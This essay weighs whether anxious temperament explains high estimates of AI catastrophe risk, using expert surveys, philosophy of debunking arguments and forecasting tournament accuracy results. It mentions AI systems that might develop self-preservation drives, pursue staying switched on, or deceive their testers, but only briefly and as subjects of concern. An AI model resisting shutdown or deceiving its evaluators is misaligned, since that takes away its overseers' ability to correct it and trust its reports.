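Beliefs about the pace of AI progress can move an estimate further than a large difference in anxiety would. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The difference is 1.7 in log-odds, which is what the formula gives for a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations in anxiety.

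Knowledge may matter too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements but didn't ask for probabilities, so his survey can't supply a median or spread for the formula. The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected it to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

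The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

Academics and safety researchers rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers averaged 1.57, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations of the answers. If the correlation between anxiety and disagreement were 0.3, safety researchers would need to be almost five standard deviations more anxious than academics for anxiety to explain the whole difference.

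Knowledge of safety ideas looks like a better explanation, but Field's survey can't show that it caused the concern, because people already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, and only 10% of the people he emailed responded.

### Why the true shift could be smaller

The 0.3 figure comes mostly from ratings of personal misfortunes, and trait anxiety seems to be more weakly linked to shared dangers. The closest figure for AI is a correlation of 0.14 between neuroticism and fear of AI in Germany, China and Japan. With that correlation and the spread of surveyed estimates, one standard deviation more neuroticism raises an estimate of 5% to only about 7%.

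An estimate of AI risk is also noisier than the scores in the clinical studies, because it is one answer to a hard question. The clinical scores usually average a dozen or more ratings, so their random errors partly cancel out. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10 to 20%, has said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If half the variation in estimates were random guesswork, a correlation of 0.3 would fall to about 0.21. The formula would then raise an estimate of 5% to 8%, instead of to 10%.

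Part of any correlation between anxiety and risk estimates may also come from something that affects both. A translator who loses most of her work to AI might become more anxious and also take warnings about AI more seriously. Her anxiety and her estimate would rise together even if neither affected the other, in which case helping her feel calmer would not change her estimate.

Reverse causation would also reduce the calculated effect of anxiety. If half of a correlation of 0.3 arose because high estimates make people anxious, only about 0.15 would reflect the effect of anxiety on estimates.

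### Why it could be larger

Correcting for errors in the anxiety questionnaires would raise the correlation. Suppose only half the variation in people's scores reflects real differences in anxiety, which is possible for a test with few questions. A measured correlation of 0.3 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.42, and a one-standard-deviation increase in real anxiety would raise an estimate of 5% to about 13%. Longer questionnaires have less error, so they need a smaller correction.

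People in the debate could also be much more anxious than average. For someone two standard deviations above average, the shift is 1.44 in log-odds, and removing it would lower an estimate of 20% to about 6%.

Selection into the debate can produce groups with very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to come, and partly to changes in the question and progress in AI since 2023.

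If anxiety alone explained the difference, the audience would have to be about four standard deviations more anxious than the AI researchers. A simpler explanation is that people who already think the risk is high are more likely to attend an event about it.

Anxiety could also affect the estimates of people who aren't anxious. Suppose the members of a community are on average one standard deviation more anxious than other people, which directly raises their average log-odds by 0.72. They also trust each other's judgment, so each member's log-odds go up by half of any rise in the community's average. This adds 0.36, then half of that, and so on until the total reaches 1.44, twice the direct effect. If the community's typical estimate is now 20%, it would have been about 6% without the extra anxiety.

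A survey within such a community could easily miss this, because the calm members would have raised their estimates too. To find it, a researcher would need to compare whole communities or follow people as they join one.

### What holds under other assumptions

The table repeats the calculation with different correlations and spreads. The last column gives the difference in anxiety, in standard deviations, needed to move an estimate from 0.5% to 20%.

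| Correlation | Spread in log-odds | 5% with one standard deviation more anxiety | 20% with one standard deviation less | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.4 | 7% | 15% | 11.6 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 9% | 12% | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 10% | 11% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 15% | 7% | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 15% | 7% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 28% | 3% | 2.0 |

In every row, someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance would still give it at least 3% after becoming one standard deviation calmer. A drop in anxiety of that size could lower a high estimate a good deal, but it wouldn't lower it to the 0.12% given by the skeptics in the forecasting project.

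The claim that anxiety can't explain the difference between estimates of 0.5% and 20% is less secure. It holds in the first three rows. In the next two, the gap in anxiety needed to explain that difference is about as large as the gap between the calmest and the most anxious of a dozen people, and in the last row it is smaller.

But the assumptions in those last three rows are probably too generous to the critic. A correlation of 0.5 is typical of questionnaires about students' own futures, not of research on shared dangers. Much of the spread of 4 comes from disagreements among people who all think the risk is tiny, such as one in a thousand versus one in a million. Among AI researchers whose answers were above the median, the spread was between 2.0 and 2.3 for all three versions of the question.

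The share of the disagreement that anxiety explains does not depend on how widely the estimates are spread. Even at the highest correlation in the table, three-quarters of the variation in estimates comes from other causes.

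## Does an anxious origin show that an estimate is too high?

Learning that anxiety raised someone's estimate of AI risk can be a reason to lower the estimate a little. It can't show that the estimate is too high, because that also depends on how dangerous AI is, and a person's temperament isn't evidence about that. The accuracy of someone's past forecasts is a more direct test of their judgment. So far, neither people with high estimates of AI risk nor people with low ones have proved more accurate.

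### The charge of Bulverism

One commenter on Valentine's post about infant trauma complained that the trauma idea was "too much like Bulverism". C. S. Lewis coined the term in the 1940s for assuming without argument that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. He named it after Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy who hears his mother dismiss his father's correct claim about the sides of a triangle as something he says only because he is a man.

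The genetic fallacy is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. A second commenter thought that Valentine's post came close to it. Whether someone is traumatized doesn't determine whether their argument that AI might take over is sound. This commenter added that people outside the LessWrong community also see an existential risk from AI, and asked how the community's psychology could make those people's arguments wrong. A third doubted that trauma would cloud so many accomplished researchers' judgment about AI but not about questions where others can check their answers.

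Valentine replied that he wasn't dismissing the arguments. He put the chance that AI risk is all psychological projection close to zero, though he found the idea more plausible than he thought the community did. He claimed that some bad psychological influences seem to be at work, and that such influences make it harder to tell what is real.

This reply is partly right. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it, but an estimate of 20% is a judgment as well as an argument. The person has weighed many considerations in a way that nobody else can repeat exactly, so others have to decide how far to trust the result. An estimate influenced by anxiety could still be right by luck, but the anxiety is relevant to that decision.

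Psychological explanations are easy to invent. One commenter in the same discussion repeated a suggestion that believing in doom is a good excuse for not doing the dishes. In that explanation the belief is a comfort, whereas in Valentine's it expresses pain. Both explanations could fit the same person with the same estimate, so a plausible explanation is very weak evidence that anxiety affected anyone.

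### When the cause of a belief matters

A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. But many causes do have such a connection. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

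Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a more troubling case. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to distinguish sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject this distinction, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen realized that he probably held his view because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it correct.

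Vavova objects to the response that Cohen should just look at his evidence and, if it is good, conclude that he was lucky to study somewhere that led him to the right view. She thinks this would let people ignore the plainest signs of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt the belief, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. But every belief has some irrelevant cause, so if all such causes undermined beliefs, hardly anyone could believe anything.

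She proposes that people revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief or on the arguments for it. She imagines an experiment in which you read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to push half the participants toward that conclusion. You can't use how convincing the data were as evidence that you were in the other half, because they would have seemed convincing either way. There is now a 50% chance that the images distorted your judgment, so you should be less confident that the therapy works.

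Vavova's principle requires a positive reason to suspect an error, so the mere possibility of distortion would not have been enough. White worries that if people always needed independent grounds for trusting their own reasoning, they would end up doubting everything, and requiring a positive reason avoids this.

A person who puts AI risk at 20% doesn't have to change her estimate just because a stranger online suggests that she might be anxious. She has more reason to change it if she has scored high on anxiety questionnaires for years and knows the research on probability bias. She can't then dismiss the problem by rereading the arguments for AI risk and finding them still convincing. Likewise, her critic is assuming his conclusion if his only reason for thinking that anxiety misled her is his own belief that AI is harmless.

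### What the inference leaves out

Written out, the critic's inference has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An anxious temperament raised this person's estimate.
2. An anxious temperament has no connection with whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore, the estimate is too high.

The first premise is about a particular person, and critics rarely have evidence for it. The second is true of trait anxiety, which most people have long before they hear of AI risk. It is less clearly true of state anxiety, because if a reader is frightened by something alarming she has just learned, her fear is connected to the evidence.

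Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without four further conditions:

- the temperament acts on the estimate directly, and not by leading the person to evidence;
- it pushes estimates in a known direction;
- the push is large;
- the estimate the person would have given without it is about right.

A woman who worries about her health may insist on a scan that a calmer person would skip. If the scan shows a tumor, it justifies her belief that she has one, even though the belief began with anxiety. Similarly, an anxious person might read a hundred papers on AI safety because the subject frightens her. Other people should judge her estimate by what the papers contain. The worriers that Davey and colleagues studied did tend to look for more information.

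However, a search can be one-sided. Someone who reads every report of an AI system deceiving its testers, and skips the reports of systems behaving well, has a misleading selection of real evidence. So the first condition depends on what people read as well as how much. Anxiety probably acts more directly on someone who gives a number after watching a film than on someone who has studied the subject for years.

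Anxiety usually raises risk estimates, but not always. In Bouyer and colleagues' study, anxious people gave tranquilizers lower risk ratings. Some anxious people may also avoid reading about AI because it upsets them, and so keep a low estimate. Vavova points out that you can't generally correct for an influence without knowing how it affected you. If there is a 75% chance that anxiety raised an estimate and a 25% chance that it lowered it by the same amount, the best correction is half as large as it would be if anxiety had certainly raised it.

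The evidence so far suggests that the third condition is mostly not met, because a critic who knows only that someone gives an estimate of 20% can subtract only about two percentage points. A person who knows that she is anxious may also have lowered her estimate already, and a critic who lowers it again would then count the same anxiety twice.

### How good is the calm estimate?

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Let c be the error in the estimate someone would have given without the extra anxiety, and let a be the amount anxiety added, both in log-odds. The error in the actual estimate is c + a. If a is positive, removing it brings the estimate closer to the truth only if c is greater than −a/2. The correction therefore helps unless the estimate without the extra anxiety would have been too low by at least half of what anxiety added.

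For example, a shift of 0.72 turns an estimate of 5% into one of about 10%. Removing the shift improves the estimate only if the right answer is below roughly 7%. Above that, the anxious person's estimate was closer, though only by luck.

Even if nobody can prove the calm estimate correct, removing a known upward bias will improve estimates on average if the calm estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is probably the best case for making the correction, but the improvement is very small when calm estimates are unreliable. AI researchers' answers have a standard deviation of about 2.4 in log-odds, so their typical error must be at least that large, whatever the right answer is. An additional bias of 0.72 would raise a typical error of 2.4 to only about 2.5, because the squares of independent errors add (√(2.4² + 0.72²) ≈ 2.5).

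The wording of the question can matter far more than that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI in different formats. When they first saw example odds of unlikely events, their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But if ordinary people's answers depend this much on the format, a critic can't treat them as a neutral baseline for judging anxious people's estimates.

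Someone who learns that anxiety may have influenced her estimate can therefore have a reason to worry about it but not enough reason to abandon it. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such situations gray cases and argues that the worry can give a person reason to do something about it. A person in this situation might ask a calm colleague to argue the other side, or she might write down predictions that she can check in a year.

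### Calm people have temperaments too

People with high estimates sometimes reply that a calm temperament may lower estimates, and that it too has causes unrelated to AI, such as genes and a secure childhood. Calmness therefore seems as good a reason to dismiss an estimate of 0.5% as anxiety is to dismiss one of 20%.

This reply is right that calm people aren't the standard by default. Correcting an anxious person's estimate for the difference between her and the average person assumes that average anxiety doesn't bias estimates, but the average is only what is typical. If natural selection shaped ordinary anxiety, as Nesse thinks, it did so in response to dangers such as predators, and we have no particular reason to expect that anxiety to suit judgments about AI.

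Even so, the reply doesn't justify keeping a high estimate. Vavova concludes that Cohen, who thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to study philosophy, should be less confident of his view. A Harvard graduate in the same position should be less confident too. Similarly, if temperament raised one person's estimate to 20% and lowered another's to 0.5%, each has a reason to move toward the other's estimate.

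The two influences may also differ in strength. Vavova imagines a version of the story in which Harvard's leading philosopher was far more charismatic than Oxford's, so Harvard students were more likely to adopt their teacher's views without good reason. Cohen could then worry less about having gone to Oxford. In Strunk and colleagues' first study, the pessimism of people with many depressive symptoms was clearer than the optimism of people with few. If AI risk estimates work the same way, a severely depressed person has more reason to distrust her estimate than a cheerful person has to distrust his. But that study was about everyday events in people's own lives.

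Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can reasonably keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. To dismiss opponents because of their temperament, a person would need some reason to think that temperament biases those opponents more than it biases them. Neither side of the AI debate has measured its own temperament or the other's, so for now neither can defend its estimates this way.

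### Can anxiety make people better at inquiry?

Some philosophers think that anxiety can help people find the truth. In his 2018 book *The Anxious Mind*, Charlie Kurth argues that one kind of anxiety is a response to uncertainty about what to do, and that it prompts people to gather information and think again. A doctor who feels uneasy about a diagnosis may order another test and find that the first one was wrong. Juliette Vazard argues that epistemic anxiety alerts people to the possibility that they are wrong about something important, and that obsessive-compulsive disorder shows what can happen when it malfunctions.

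If they are right, anxiety may have led some people with high AI risk estimates to examine the subject more carefully. The first condition would then not hold for these people, and the anxious origin of their estimates might even count slightly in the estimates' favor.

But a feeling can start an inquiry without making it a good one. Davey and Meeten argue that worriers may keep worrying only because they still feel bad. A person who checks the stove for the tenth time has learned nothing since the first check. Anxious people may also look harder for overlooked dangers than for overlooked reassuring facts. The doctor's unease is useful only if it would also make her question a frightening diagnosis.

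Kurth's argument also applies best to passing anxiety about a particular uncertainty, whereas the critics' charge is about anxiety as a lasting trait. Among the students Davey and colleagues studied, trait anxiety was associated with less logical analysis. Anxiety may explain why someone began to study AI risk, but we need other evidence to judge the quality of their work.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

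A person's past forecasts are one source of evidence about whether their estimates tend to be too high. A track record measures the combined effect of everything that influences the person's forecasts, so a researcher doesn't have to separate anxiety from knowledge or wishful thinking.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends collecting such records for AI by running forecasting tournaments on events six to 24 months away. It argues that knowing which types of forecaster best predict AI progress would help people decide how much weight to give each type's longer-range forecasts. A US government-sponsored tournament held from 2011 to 2015 showed that scoring forecasts can identify people who predict unusually well.

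The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known test of this idea for existential risks. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields related to threats to humanity estimated the long-run risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They also answered many questions about nearer events. The institute gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another.

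According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, in percentage points, and least about nuclear war.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. A general tendency to see danger would produce this pattern, so it gives the critics some support. But the pattern could also arise because some people are more reluctant than others to give very small probabilities for anything, or because many participants belonged to a community that discusses all of these risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

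Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Few participants in the study changed their minds. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong.

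That explanation fits the results, and it is a reason to be wary of long-range forecasts. But a generally gloomy temperament should affect short-range forecasts as well, as depressive symptoms did in Strunk and colleagues' research. The results are also consistent with an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable than it was in 2022.

### Who forecast more accurately?

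By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Those 38 questions covered AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

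| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. AI's unexpectedly fast improvement probably explains all four outcomes. If so, they favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor much closer to three than to 65, which is roughly what multiplying the ratios would give if the outcomes were independent.

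Both groups expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. For instance, the median expert expected companies to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

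Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The correlations between individual participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were also all close to zero. People who gave high estimates of AI risk predicted the near future about as well as people who gave low ones.

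This counts against the idea that high estimates come from a general inability to judge probabilities, since a person who is badly miscalibrated about everything should have done worse on these questions. It also weakens the argument, often made by the superforecasters' supporters, that their track record is a reason to prefer their low estimates. One commenter on the tournament noted that several forecasters with excellent records give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was small and selective.

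### Worried forecasters and AI in 2025

A later survey tested a group that was unusually worried about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes answers from 421 people, mostly recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. They predicted where various measures would stand at the end of 2025, and some also gave ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the actual value. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of such ranges should contain it.

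| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
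| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across all seven measures, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal 80%. The group was somewhat overconfident about revenue, cybersecurity and public opinion, and slightly underconfident about some of the other benchmarks.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. If these people habitually exaggerated the dangers of AI, we might have expected a higher figure than 30% for the last one. (OpenAI decides its own ratings, though, so they aren't an independent measure of danger.)

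They did overestimate how much the public would worry about technology. Karger and colleagues found a similar error in the tournament, where strong believers in AI risk overestimated how much others shared their concern. People who worry about AI may therefore misjudge how much others worry, even when they predict the technology fairly well.

Epoch AI didn't compare the accuracy of people with high and low risk estimates, and the survey had no separate group of calm people. Only about a third of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and these people may have been more careful than the rest. The results make it hard to claim that worried people can't forecast AI, but they don't show that worried people forecast it better than other people.

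### What near-term accuracy can't settle

None of the resolved questions was about extinction, and skill at forecasting those questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Predicting a benchmark score mostly requires knowing the recent trend. In the tournament, two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such formulas are little help in estimating a danger that would come from a break in the trend.

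The participants may also have been unusual. About half of the experts who started the tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If experts with a particular outlook were more likely to stay, those who finished would poorly represent experts in general.

Small probabilities are hard to test even with a good sample. Suppose one forecaster gives each disaster in a series of independent possible disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 10% chance. Each disaster that doesn't happen favors the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The record would favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1 only after 32 disasters had all failed to happen, and there is no such series for human extinction.

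Events over the next few years may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute, in its project with the skeptics and the concerned participants, looked for short-term questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer. It expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will be another test of who understood the pace of AI progress, but people who agree that such a system exists can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.
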